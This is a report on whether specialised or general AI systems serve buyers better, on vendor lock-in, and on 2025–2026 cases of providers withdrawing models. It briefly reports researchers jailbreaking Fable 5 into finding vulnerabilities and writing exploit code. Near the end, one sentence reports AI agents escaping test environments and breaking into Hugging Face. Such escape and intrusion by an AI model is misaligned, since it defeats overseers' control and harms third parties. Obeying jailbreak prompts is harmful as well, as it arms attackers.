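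Some lawyers point to fabricated citations as a reason to avoid general chatbots. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) counts more than 400 court cases worldwide in which someone relied on citations or statutes that an AI tool invented, and reports that consumer chatbots caused most of them. These figures can't give an error rate, because they don't include how many people used each kind of tool without incident. People who represent themselves in court, for example, are much more likely to have ChatGPT than a subscription to a legal database.

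### Weather, proteins and images

Specialised models have the clearest advantage where the data isn't text. ECMWF's weather model, AIFS, has learned to calculate how the pressure and temperature at every point on a map will change over the next week. A language model hasn't, though it can describe a cold front or look up a forecast that a dedicated model has produced.

Developers of general models seem to accept that some work calls for specialised ones. Google DeepMind makes the general model Gemini, but it also built AlphaFold for protein structures and GraphCast for weather. Kerry and Mishra report that most systems for medical imaging and autonomous driving use specialised models too. They also list Alibaba's separate models for code, mathematics and audio. A general model can learn a lot about code and mathematics from text, so the case for a separate model is probably weaker in those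 fields than in weather forecasting.

Kerry and Mishra also claim that general tools are "rapidly absorbing" work that specialised systems used to do, including medical imaging, facial recognition and fraud detection. This seems to contradict their point about imaging. They reconcile the two by describing the general model as a front end through which businesses reach specialised models that still do the underlying work. They don't give figures that separate cases where a general model replaced a specialised one from cases where it only gave people a new way to reach one. Their employer, the Brookings Institution, receives donations from Meta, Google and Amazon, which sell both general and specialised models.

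Legal research already has an example of the front-end arrangement. Midpage, one of the three specialised systems in the Vals report, is also available inside ChatGPT through an integration. The lawyer uses a general assistant, but the quality of the research depends largely on Midpage. This adds some ways to fail, because ChatGPT has to call Midpage when it is needed, send it the right question and report the answer faithfully.

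### The argument that specialists should win

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialised systems should, in principle, outperform general ones. In their view, people only look general because they can't see what they are unable to do. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever but whom an ordinary computer program can beat easily. They see human intelligence as a set of specialised abilities that evolution selected, and think researchers are wrong to treat it as a model of general intelligence.

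One mathematical argument for specialisation uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Averaged over every possible problem, no method does better than any other. Suppose a program has seen three rainy days and has to predict the fourth. If every sequence of weather is equally likely, rain follows half the time, so any prediction rule will be right half the time. In the real world rainy days tend to come in runs, so a program that predicts more rain will do better, because its assumption fits the problem.

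The theorem rules out a system that is best at every possible problem, and Goldfeder and colleagues use it against definitions of AI that imply such a system. It doesn't show that a separate system will be best for each task people pay for. Those tasks are a tiny and unusual part of all possible problems, and many of them share patterns that one model can use, just as the assumption about rainy days works in thousands of towns.

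Their main example of how limited resources go further on fewer tasks is AlphaFold, which set a new standard for predicting protein structures through training and design choices specific to that task. They conclude that a system which folds both proteins and laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either. But they make an exception for systems that specialise internally, such as models that route each query to different parts of themselves. This makes their claim hard to test, because they could count a general model that matched AlphaFold as internally specialised.

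Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, rejected this argument's view of human intelligence before the paper appeared. In December 2025 he wrote on X that Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis defines general intelligence as the ability to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks human brains have it. Elon Musk agreed with him.

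Goldfeder and colleagues reply that even if a brain could in principle learn anything computable, real people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Both sides could be right, because Hassabis is talking about what a system could learn without those limits. The reply is more relevant to a hospital choosing software, which has to work within the limits, but Goldfeder and colleagues don't say how many useful tasks one system can do well on a realistic budget.

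Goldfeder and colleagues accept the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on expert knowledge. They expect that builders of protein models will need to know less and less about proteins, but they think those models will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. Medical question answering is a difficult case for their view, since GPT-4 did very well without specialising in medicine. They could answer that GPT-4 had a much larger budget than a medical model.

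Goldfeder and colleagues report no new experiments. They suggest judging AI by how quickly it learns new tasks, and they favour systems that build an internal model of how the world works, an approach LeCun has long promoted. The medical and legal tests don't measure this speed, which would matter most to a buyer whose tasks change often. For that buyer, a general system that needs only new instructions may already be the quickest to adapt.

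### Cost, speed and hardware

Specialised systems can be much faster. LegalOn says its product reviews a contract in 2.3 seconds, against 40.4 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6. The difference matters most when somebody is waiting for each answer, because a company can run many reviews at the same time.

On price, the buyer has to include the cost of mistakes. If c is the price of one task, e the share of tasks the system gets wrong and h the average cost of a mistake, then

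expected cost per task = c + e · h

Suppose a specialised model costs 0.1 cents per task and gets 5% wrong, while a general model costs 1 cent and gets 4% wrong. Including the cost of mistakes, the specialised model is cheaper if each mistake costs less than 90 cents, and the general model is cheaper if it costs more. If sending an email to the wrong department wastes 20 cents of somebody's time, the specialised model costs 1.1 cents per email and the general one 1.8 cents. If a missed contract clause costs $50, the specialised model costs about $2.50 per clause and the general one about $2.01.

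A specialised model can be both cheaper to run and more accurate than a general one. The small TranslateGemma was both when compared with its larger general relative. Paying more for a general model doesn't always improve accuracy. Drozdov and colleagues found that, on their legal questions, models that cost more to run, took more steps or used their tools more often weren't more accurate. Because they compared different models, their result doesn't show that any one model would do just as well if it worked for less time.

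Small models are easier for users to run on their own machines. At two bytes per parameter, a common way of storing them, the 12-billion-parameter version of TranslateGemma takes up 24 gigabytes, which fits on a single powerful graphics card. A model the size of Flan-PaLM needs more than 1,000 gigabytes and a server with many such cards. A hospital that has to keep its records in-house can't run a closed model itself, so it has to compare specialised tools with the best open-weight model it can run, which may be weaker than the general models in the published tests.

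A specialised product may still run only on its maker's servers. OpenEvidence, for example, is an online service, so a hospital that uses it has to send its questions to the company. According to TechTarget, the *Nature Medicine* study suggests that hospitals should build their own language models on their own records and use general models alongside them for less sensitive work. This would protect the most private data, but the hospital would have to pay for building, testing and updating a model.

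### What decides which system wins

A specialist's most durable advantage is probably access to data that general developers don't have. These data are physical measurements in weather forecasting and curated sources in medicine and law. Curated sources are easier to match than measurements. When Vals published its research report, it expected the gap in source quality to narrow as general products got "deep research" features, which search for longer before they answer. A publisher can keep its database closed or license it to a general developer, in which case the specialist's advantage lasts only as long as the contract allows.

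Specialised systems also benefit from a measurable target. Meteorologists can compare every forecast with the weather that followed, and biologists can compare a predicted protein structure with one determined in the laboratory. Developers can then train a model directly on the result users care about, and buyers can check whether it works. Legal and medical advice has no such automatic check. In those fields, different graders using different criteria picked different winners, and it is harder to confirm that a specialised system is better.

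Whether specialising is worthwhile depends on the volume of work. Someone has to gather examples, adapt the model and test it before it can be used. If this costs $20,000 and saves one cent per task, the buyer needs two million tasks to recover the money. A large translation service might handle that many in a week, while a small law firm might never reach that number. The firm could instead buy a specialised product whose maker spreads the cost over many customers.

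The specialist also has to recover that money before a new general model catches up. The three medical studies of 2026 tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol, all within a few months. A product tied to one model can fall behind quickly, while one whose value is in its documents and workflow can replace its model and keep the rest. Buyers often can't tell which kind they have. Feng and colleagues could identify the version of OpenEvidence they tested only by its date, 15 June 2026, because the company doesn't number its versions.

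A buyer can test a specialised product's claim by giving a current general model the same documents and instructions and asking both systems questions from the buyer's own work. If the general model does as well, the specialised product's advantage was its library or its design, which the buyer might get more cheaply elsewhere. If the specialised product still does better, its model has probably learned something useful. Zhao and colleagues didn't give their general models a document search. *Legal Research Bench*, from Vals, gave one to thirteen general models but compared them only with each other. A hospital or law firm that wants to know why a specialised product is better will therefore have to run this test itself, with graders who don't know which system wrote which answer.

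## How users become dependent on one general system

A firm that picks the best AI system today will probably still be using it when a better one comes out, because by then its staff will have built their work around the old one. A user is dependent on a supplier if the user would lose a lot when the supplier changed its terms or withdrew its system. This dependence can build up in stages. A firm tries a system, connects it to daily work, invests in things that work only with that supplier, loses its alternatives, and ends up with little power to refuse a worse deal. The evidence is good for the early stages but much weaker for the later ones.

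### Trial and integration

Large firms rarely try just one supplier. For *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed executives at 100 of the world's largest companies and found that 81% of the companies were testing or using at least three model families. Less than a year earlier, the share was 68%. Okta, which sells software for signing in to workplace applications, analysed sign-in records from more than 20,000 organisations. Most used more than one AI platform in June 2026, and the share using only one had fallen by 1.2 percentage points in a month. Okta gains when firms use many platforms, and a16z, the investment firm that published the survey, owns a stake in OpenAI.

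These figures don't show that a firm could replace one supplier with another. Wang, Kahl and Xu found that firms choose different developers for different work. OpenAI leads in general chatbots and customer support, for example, and Anthropic in software development and data analysis. A bank that uses OpenAI for customer emails and Anthropic for code has two suppliers but no backup for either task. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11% of enterprise teams changed model provider in the past year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from an existing supplier. Some of those teams may have stayed because they were satisfied, so the low rate of switching doesn't prove dependence.

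Integration starts when a firm connects the system to its records, permissions and routines. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives the example of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Engineers have to configure them, decide what they may access and build them into the process that automatically tests new code. A firm that changes agents has to do much of this again. Use can also spread to nearly everyone in a department. OpenAI, the supplier, reports 98% adoption among advisor teams at Morgan Stanley, though that figure doesn't measure how hard its product would be to replace.

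### Investments that fit one supplier

Prompts, the written instructions a firm gives a model, are the most obvious investment, but they may tie a firm to one model less than people assume. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) took prompts that researchers had tuned for one model and gave them to others, whose accuracy fell by 1.4% on average from its earlier level. Transfers did better on chess puzzles in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), where 31 of 49 helped and 16 did harm. However, the prompt that helped its own model most made five of the seven other models worse. A firm that tunes its prompts very closely to one model may therefore have more to redo if it switches.

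When users change models, testing probably takes more work than rewriting. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a commercial question-answering system whose team had to check each candidate model for quality, cost, and speed in every region the system served, and had to adapt the prompt before it could compare the models fairly. Users face this work roughly every 12 months because suppliers retire old models. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the developers of an application called Tursio found moving to newer models a significant effort even with a prepared set of tests, and that their prompts grew from a few lines to a page. So a firm has to do some migration work even if it never changes supplier.

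*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that firms find it harder to leave a supplier that stores their documents or the system's memory of past work, so the cost of leaving can rise while the price of using a model falls. Open standards such as MCP, a protocol for connecting models to other software, make it easier to reconnect data to a new system, but the application still controls things like sign-in and which models are available.

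OpenAI's finance product stores and indexes data from several financial publishers on OpenAI's servers, while Anthropic's connects to each publisher's system, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Targets the Work Junior Bankers Do*. A bank that leaves OpenAI might have to negotiate data contracts it didn't need before, while one that leaves Anthropic should be able to keep any contracts it already has.

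Habit can also keep people using the system they already have. Wang, Kahl and Xu found that many OpenAI customers have stayed with its older models, often because they adopted them early and the models still "work well enough".

### Lost alternatives and weak bargaining power

A firm loses alternatives when it no longer has the people or tools to use them. Wang, Kahl and Xu report that large firms are moving away from fine-tuning their own models, and that many expect to switch from systems they built to packaged products. More than a third prefer closed models, partly because they have few AI specialists. Each choice can be sensible, but together they leave a firm with fewer people who could set up a replacement.

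The surveys record what firms buy and don't test whether staff could still do the work without the system, so loss of skill is a reasonable worry that still needs measuring. The founder of Autonomize AI, which sells AI to healthcare companies, describes a related loss in TechRadar's *Why every enterprise needs an AI model exit strategy*. A clinician who corrects an AI system gives the organisation useful knowledge, but that knowledge may be stored only on the supplier's platform. He suggests that organisations run the same work on several models before they need to switch, which would also reveal unnoticed dependencies.

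*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) draws on two older results in economics about what a supplier can do once its customers find it hard to leave. Klemperer (1995) explained how switching costs, meaning the money, time and lost quality involved in moving to another supplier, give firms power over existing customers. Farrell and Shapiro (1988) described an "invest then harvest" pattern, in which a supplier wins customers with good terms and charges them more later.

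There is little sign yet that providers are generally raising prices on dependent users. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) calculates that the price of output at least as good as GPT-3's fell about 600-fold between June 2020 and early 2026. But users still pay more than they would need to if they wanted only raw capability. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites an estimate that moving work to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year. It attributes the gap to reliability, integration and the wish to avoid migration. Of these, only the wish to avoid migration is clearly lock-in, since customers might gladly pay for reliability.

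### When leaving pays

Lock-in means that a user stays with a supplier it would leave if moving were free. Let S be the switching cost, p the extra price per year compared with an equally good alternative, and T the number of years the user plans ahead. The user stays as long as

p · T < S

With a switching cost of $150,000 and a three-year horizon, the supplier can add up to $50,000 a year before leaving pays.

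The firm still faces the switching cost after the three years are over. If it again plans three years ahead, it will accept the same extra price, and after nine years it will have paid $450,000 to avoid a $150,000 cost. If it had planned nine years ahead from the start, it would have left at anything above about $16,700 a year, so short planning periods help the supplier.

The extra cost of leaving a supplier, compared with staying, is lowest when the supplier retires a model. If moving to the same supplier's next model would cost the firm $60,000 anyway, leaving costs only $90,000 more than staying, and the supplier can add no more than $30,000 a year to the firm's bill.

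Competition can also make leaving worthwhile, even if the supplier has changed nothing. If a firm pays $200,000 a year and the price of an equally good system falls to $120,000, the firm is paying $80,000 extra, which is above the $50,000 limit.

### How a developer and a specialist divide the revenue

Some of the users most exposed to a general developer are firms that build products on its model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, model the bargain between a general developer and a specialist of this kind. The two sides begin by agreeing on δ, the developer's share of the revenue. The developer then invests in the general model and brings its performance to α₀, at a cost of φ₀. Last, the specialist adapts the model to its field and raises performance to α₁, at a cost of φ₁. The revenue, r, depends on the final performance, and in the simplest version the two are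 equal. The profits are:

developer's profit = δ · r(α₁) − φ₀(α₀)

specialist's profit = (1 − δ) · r(α₁) − φ₁(α₁; α₀)

Laufer and colleagues solve the game in detail for costs that rise with the square of the improvement. The developer's cost is φ₀ = c₀α₀² and the specialist's is φ₁ = c₁(α₁ − α₀)². The developer then brings performance to δ/(2c₀), and the specialist adds (1 − δ)/(2c₁). Each side invests more when its share is larger.

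For example, suppose that c₀ is 1/12 and c₁ is 1/24, so that improving the model costs the specialist half as much as it costs the developer. In millions of dollars, the results are:

| Developer's share | Revenue | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 10 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Two thirds | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| All | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Even a developer that could dictate the deal would take only two thirds of the revenue. If it took everything, the specialist would have no reason to improve the model, and the developer's profit would fall from $4 million to $3 million. In general, a developer with full control would take a share of c₀/(2c₀ − c₁) when the specialist has lower costs, and all the revenue otherwise. Combined profit is highest at a share of c₁/(c₀ + c₁), which is one third here, so the developer's preferred deal reduces combined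 profit by $1 million.

Laufer and colleagues also allow for many specialists, each in a different field. Those called contributors improve the model before selling it, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers do not use it. A lone specialist can prevent the model from being built by refusing a deal, but when there are many, one refusal only reduces the number of fields the model reaches, so each has less power.

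The model leaves out several things that matter for dependence. It has only one general developer, so a specialist can't threaten to go to a rival. The two sides fix the split before they invest, whereas a real supplier can often raise its price after the specialist has spent money it can't get back. The model also assumes that both sides get nothing if they fail to agree, but a developer that could sell its own product in the specialist's field would still earn something. If that product would earn it $3.5 million in the example, the developer would refuse any share below about 43%, which rules out the split with the highest combined profit.

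### When the supplier becomes a competitor

A developer of general-purpose AI can enter a market that its own customers already serve, as has happened in investment banking. Rogo, a startup founded by former junior bankers, sells software that updates financial models and drafts client presentations. It runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, according to Semafor's *The investment banking AI push is a rising tide* (2026), and both companies now compete with it.

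Anthropic launched a version of Claude for financial analysis in July 2025 and added agents for tasks such as reviewing company earnings in May 2026. OpenAI hired more than 100 former investment bankers in 2025 to train its financial products. In September 2026 it released ChatGPT for Financial Services, developed with the banks Morgan Stanley and Evercore. *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI hopes this will be "the one product" that large banks need.

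A general developer already has the model and mainly lacks expertise and data. It can hire the expertise or get it from customers. Nicholas Lin, who heads Anthropic's financial products, said in Mint's *Anthropic rolls out new Claude financial agents as OpenAI rivalry escalates* that the company brings customers' feedback to the model but doesn't train on their clients' data. A developer can license data from the companies that supply the specialists. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker's 2 a.m. Shift* (2026) notes that financial data providers sell to both and earn money whichever AI product wins. A developer can get both the expertise and the data without looking at what Rogo sends to its models.

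A developer can also use its position as a supplier against a rival. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a company that sells access to its AI system while competing with the buyers. The danger is greatest for products designed around one model's features. Rogo uses several models, which gives it some protection.

Jasper, which sold AI writing software, shows how much harm this dependence can do. The head of Boltzbit, an AI company, argues in TechRadar's *When the model takes away the moat* that Jasper lost its main market when ChatGPT added free writing features. Its revenue fell from about $120 million in 2023 to about $55 million in 2024. Jasper survived by concentrating on the needs of large companies.

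Rogo had grown to more than 350 clients and 50,000 users by its own count, according to The Straits Times' *AI start-up that upends junior bankers’ work sets up in Singapore*. One banker told Semafor that Rogo was already part of employees' workflows, and that this would matter even if OpenAI released a better product. *3个月估值翻2倍！这家AI金融独角兽，要抢华尔街分析师“饭碗”了*, from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how this happens. Rogo sends former bankers and engineers to work in its clients' offices. In one week of July 2026, Rogo and its clients built more than 2,450 custom agents. Each agent follows a bank's own templates and methods, and the bank would have to rebuild it to switch suppliers.

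A specialist's integration also locks customers in, possibly more tightly than a general chatbot does. 华尔街见闻's *华尔街最火的“金融AI”创始人* reports that Citi and Barclays have invested in Rogo, which gives some of its customers a financial reason to stay as well. In the same article, Rogo's chief executive, Gabe Stengel, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will never want to build some of the infrastructure that banks need, such as secure rooms where merging companies exchange documents. He may be right, but a bank that relies on Rogo for that infrastructure will find Rogo harder to leave. Rogo's co-founder John Willett told Bloomberg, in a story republished by The Straits Times, that the company wants to be the "top-to-bottom operating system for the whole bank". If it succeeds, its customers will again depend on a broad system, this time owned by Rogo. They also face a separate risk because Rogo relies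 on other companies' models.

### What one system saves, and what weakens lock-in

Buying one general system also saves money. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026) promises that banks can use its built-in data without negotiating separate contracts or setting up connectors. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* describes how a firm with four suppliers has to review four sets of security arrangements, reconcile four billing systems and measure staff use in four places. In the a16z survey, 65% of firms preferred to buy from established suppliers when they could, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing.

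A locked-in firm isn't necessarily worse off. If one system saves $30,000 a year in integration, training and contracts, a firm that pays $20,000 extra for it is still $10,000 ahead. The firm also has to allow for the chance that the supplier cuts it off, which a price comparison leaves out.

Suppliers find it harder to exploit lock-in when users can choose from cheap models of similar quality. An open-weight model can hold prices down even if few users switch to it, because suppliers know that they could. Prices for the most capable models have not followed the general fall, however, because developers charge a large premium for models that reason at length. A firm that needs the best model will therefore have fewer alternatives than a firm that only needs to sort emails.

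Usage data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software access to many companies' models, suggests that some users switch easily. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that closed models from the four leading US developers accounted for only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic by July 2026, although their total use was still rising. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that people using the same application often mixed models, but it also notes that OpenRouter's traffic comes disproportionately from programming and role-playing applications. OpenRouter's users have also already chosen a tool that makes switching easy, so a bank with its data inside ChatGPT is likely to switch far more slowly.

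Firms can lower their switching costs by approving a second supplier before they need one. Suppose the $150,000 switching cost consists of $50,000 for security reviews, contracts and data connections, plus $10,000 for each of ten tasks. Moving a single task to a new supplier then costs $60,000, so over three years the current supplier can overcharge for that task by up to $20,000 a year, whether it sells a general system or a tool for that task alone. If the firm has already approved and connected a second supplier that can do the work, moving the task costs only $10,000, and the limit falls to about $3,300 a year.

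## What happened when providers withdrew access

Approving a second supplier is worthwhile only if the first one might really withdraw its system. Suppliers did so several times in 2025 and 2026, for reasons including a government order, company takeovers and the routine retirement of old models. Most users could switch to something nearly as good, and the best data, from software developers, show little lost output. But those data concern a model that people had used for only three days. A system that a firm has spent years building into its work could be much harder to replace.

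### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defence against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then got round Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

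At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control directive covering all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

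Users had a few hours' notice at most. The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent a greeting to Fable 5 about once a minute, and the model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., a little over four and a half hours after the directive arrived. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) also records the error message, which directed users to Opus 4.8, an older Claude model. Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 and all its other models running.

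Users couldn't tell how long the suspension would last, because the government gave no details of its concern in its letter. Anthropic owned the model but could not keep selling it. The company called the order a misunderstanding and argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, more than 100 according to 9to5Mac. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide on its own services the next day, after about 19 days. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited a little longer.

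When access returned, users got a more restricted service than before. Anthropic had added a filter that, by the company's own figures, blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also stopped more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Subscribers could use Fable 5 for only half of their weekly allowance. This arrangement was initially set to end on 7 July, after which they would have to buy credits to use the model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints about these limits and about blocked questions on basic biology.

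Anthropic extended the deadline, and from 20 July it included Fable 5 in its more expensive plans, again for half of the allowance. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, credits competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the change. A week earlier, he wrote that OpenAI was winning users because he and others could not be sure how long Fable would stay available. That is one observer's impression, but it is consistent with Anthropic's decision.

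### What Fable 5's users moved to

The order took effect for everyone at once, whatever they were working on, so it is possible to measure how useful the model was. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. She used data from GitHub, a code-sharing site, including pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. Claude's coding tool normally adds a line to its work naming the model.

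While Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of these developers' pull requests named it. During the suspension, that share fell to 0.9%, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. Most developers therefore switched models within a day and stayed with the same supplier.

Opus 4.8 scored 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability, but the developers' finished work hardly changed. Hua compared the Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. She estimates that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests accepted within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of 1.4 to a rise of 4.3. The Fable 5 users each opened about five pull requests a day, or roughly 95 during the 19-day suspension. Each would have had about one fewer accepted if the effect was 1.4 points, and about four fewer if it was 4.3, the top of the range.

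Acceptance is a weak test of quality. Before Fable 5 came out, the same developers had 92.7% of their pull requests accepted within a week, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had accepted their own work in 95% of the ones that went through, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A developer might have accepted poorer code from Opus 4.8, or spent longer correcting it, and neither would appear in the figures. The study does show that work continued. It covers public projects, so a company that formally reviews every change might have noticed more of a difference.

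Only 26.9% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5 in the two weeks after it came back. The group may have found Opus 4.8 good enough, or the new filter and limits may have put them off. Hua's data don't show which.

Some users probably left Anthropic altogether. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) found that Anthropic's share of traffic on OpenRouter fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6% two weeks later, while the share of GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached 6.7%. The analysis attributes most of this to the ban. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, with open weights and at a tenth of Fable 5's price, and would have won some users anyway.

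The figures also exaggerate GLM's rise. The weekly table shows GLM's share as zero before the ban, but the same analysis includes about 63 billion tokens (fragments of text) a day for an older GLM model, which would be between 1% and 2% of the total. Anthropic's share had been 19.1% in the week before the launch, so part of the later fall reversed a brief rise. Its traffic fell by only about 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens a week to 5.63 trillion, even though its best model was no longer available.

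Companies that had connected Fable 5 to their own software had more work to do than a programmer who could pick another model from a menu. Greenberg Traurig warned that some tools adopt a supplier's latest model automatically, so a firm might be using Fable 5 without having chosen it. It also advised firms to check their customer contracts, data rules and validation procedures before moving work to another model. Firms with only American staff also lost access. The research company Forrester judged that direct losses were limited because few firms could have got far with the model in three days, according to *Quantitative Analysis*.

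A backup from another American company might not have helped much. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first. If a firm relied on Anthropic and kept OpenAI in reserve, one government could restrict the newest models from both. An open-weight model on the firm's own machines would have kept running.

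In an earlier dispute, some users lost access even to Opus. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a version of its model without safeguards against use in mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the Defense Department and its partners could no longer use any Anthropic product. A defence contractor that had no part in the dispute but relied on Claude had to find another supplier.

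### Takeovers and commercial disputes

Cursor is a coding program that lets users choose between models from several developers. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that Elon Musk's companies had broken their contracts before, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for.

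OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. To get around the cutoff, users could connect their own OpenAI accounts or go through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. These workarounds would not have preserved some of Cursor's most convenient features, which work only with models that Cursor itself supplies, according to Popular AI's *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (2026). A co-founder of Anthropic also promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026).

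OpenAI did not go through with the cutoff. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and adds its newest ones, including Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the deal also strengthens protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs. Neither side disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI hasn't explained why it reversed its decision.

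The threat was still disruptive. OpenAI had said in August that it would give Cursor no future models, and if it kept to that, Cursor's users had no direct access to its latest models until December. A firm that spent the autumn moving its programmers to another tool did so for a cutoff that didn't happen, while a firm that waited avoided that expense but was relying on negotiations it couldn't see.

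In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that the company had been given less than five days' notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf's users could connect their own Anthropic accounts or choose another developer's model. The OpenAI takeover fell through, and Windsurf regained direct access in July after Cognition bought it.

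In both cases the supplier was worried about who owned the tool, which the tool's users could not change. Cursor and Windsurf offered models from several developers, so users could switch models and keep the rest of the program. Users of the supplier's own application would have had to switch both the model and the program.

### Retirements, faults and safety decisions

Developers usually give notice before they retire a model. OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that GPT-5, o3 and several related models would leave its API on 11 December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Six months is OpenAI's usual notice for a generally available model. Software that still requests GPT-5 after that date will get an error. Fine-tuned versions stop on the same day, so a firm that turned one of these models into a specialised tool will have to rebuild the tool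 on another model. GPT-5.5 has no API shutdown date yet.

The replacement may cost more. GPT-5 mini costs $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens. OpenAI's recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, costs $1 and $5, while the smaller GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50. A company that sends 100 million tokens a month and gets 10 million back pays $45 for GPT-5 mini. It would pay $150 for Terra, more than three times as much, or $15 for Luna, a third as much. The company has to test for itself whether Luna can do the job.

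Google handles some retirements differently. From 1 December 2026 it sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash to newer models, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Applications keep working, but the answers, speed and price can change. This suits a small website that nobody maintains, but a hospital that has tested one particular model would be safer with an error message, which would alert it to the change.

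Users of chat applications may get no notice. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, on the day it launched GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days, after many complained. Software that used GPT-4o through the API kept working. The users who complained had a newer model that OpenAI considered better, so a developer's ranking of its models is a poor guide to what a particular user loses when one is withdrawn.

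Technical faults also come without notice, and they can stop a supplier's whole range at once. ChatGPT and OpenAI's API failed or slowed down for many users for much of 10 June 2025. OpenAI traced the problem to a routine server update. Opus 4.8 kept running when Fable 5 was suspended, but in a general outage a supplier's older models may be down too. Users then need another supplier or a model on their own machines within minutes.

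Developers also hold systems back because they judge them unsafe. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 partially withdraws the model for this reason and automatically substitutes Opus 4.8, though the filter came out of negotiations with the government. Engadget reports that OpenAI slowed the development of Astra after its AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Such a delay makes users wait longer for an improvement but takes away nothing they already rely on.

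### Measuring the loss

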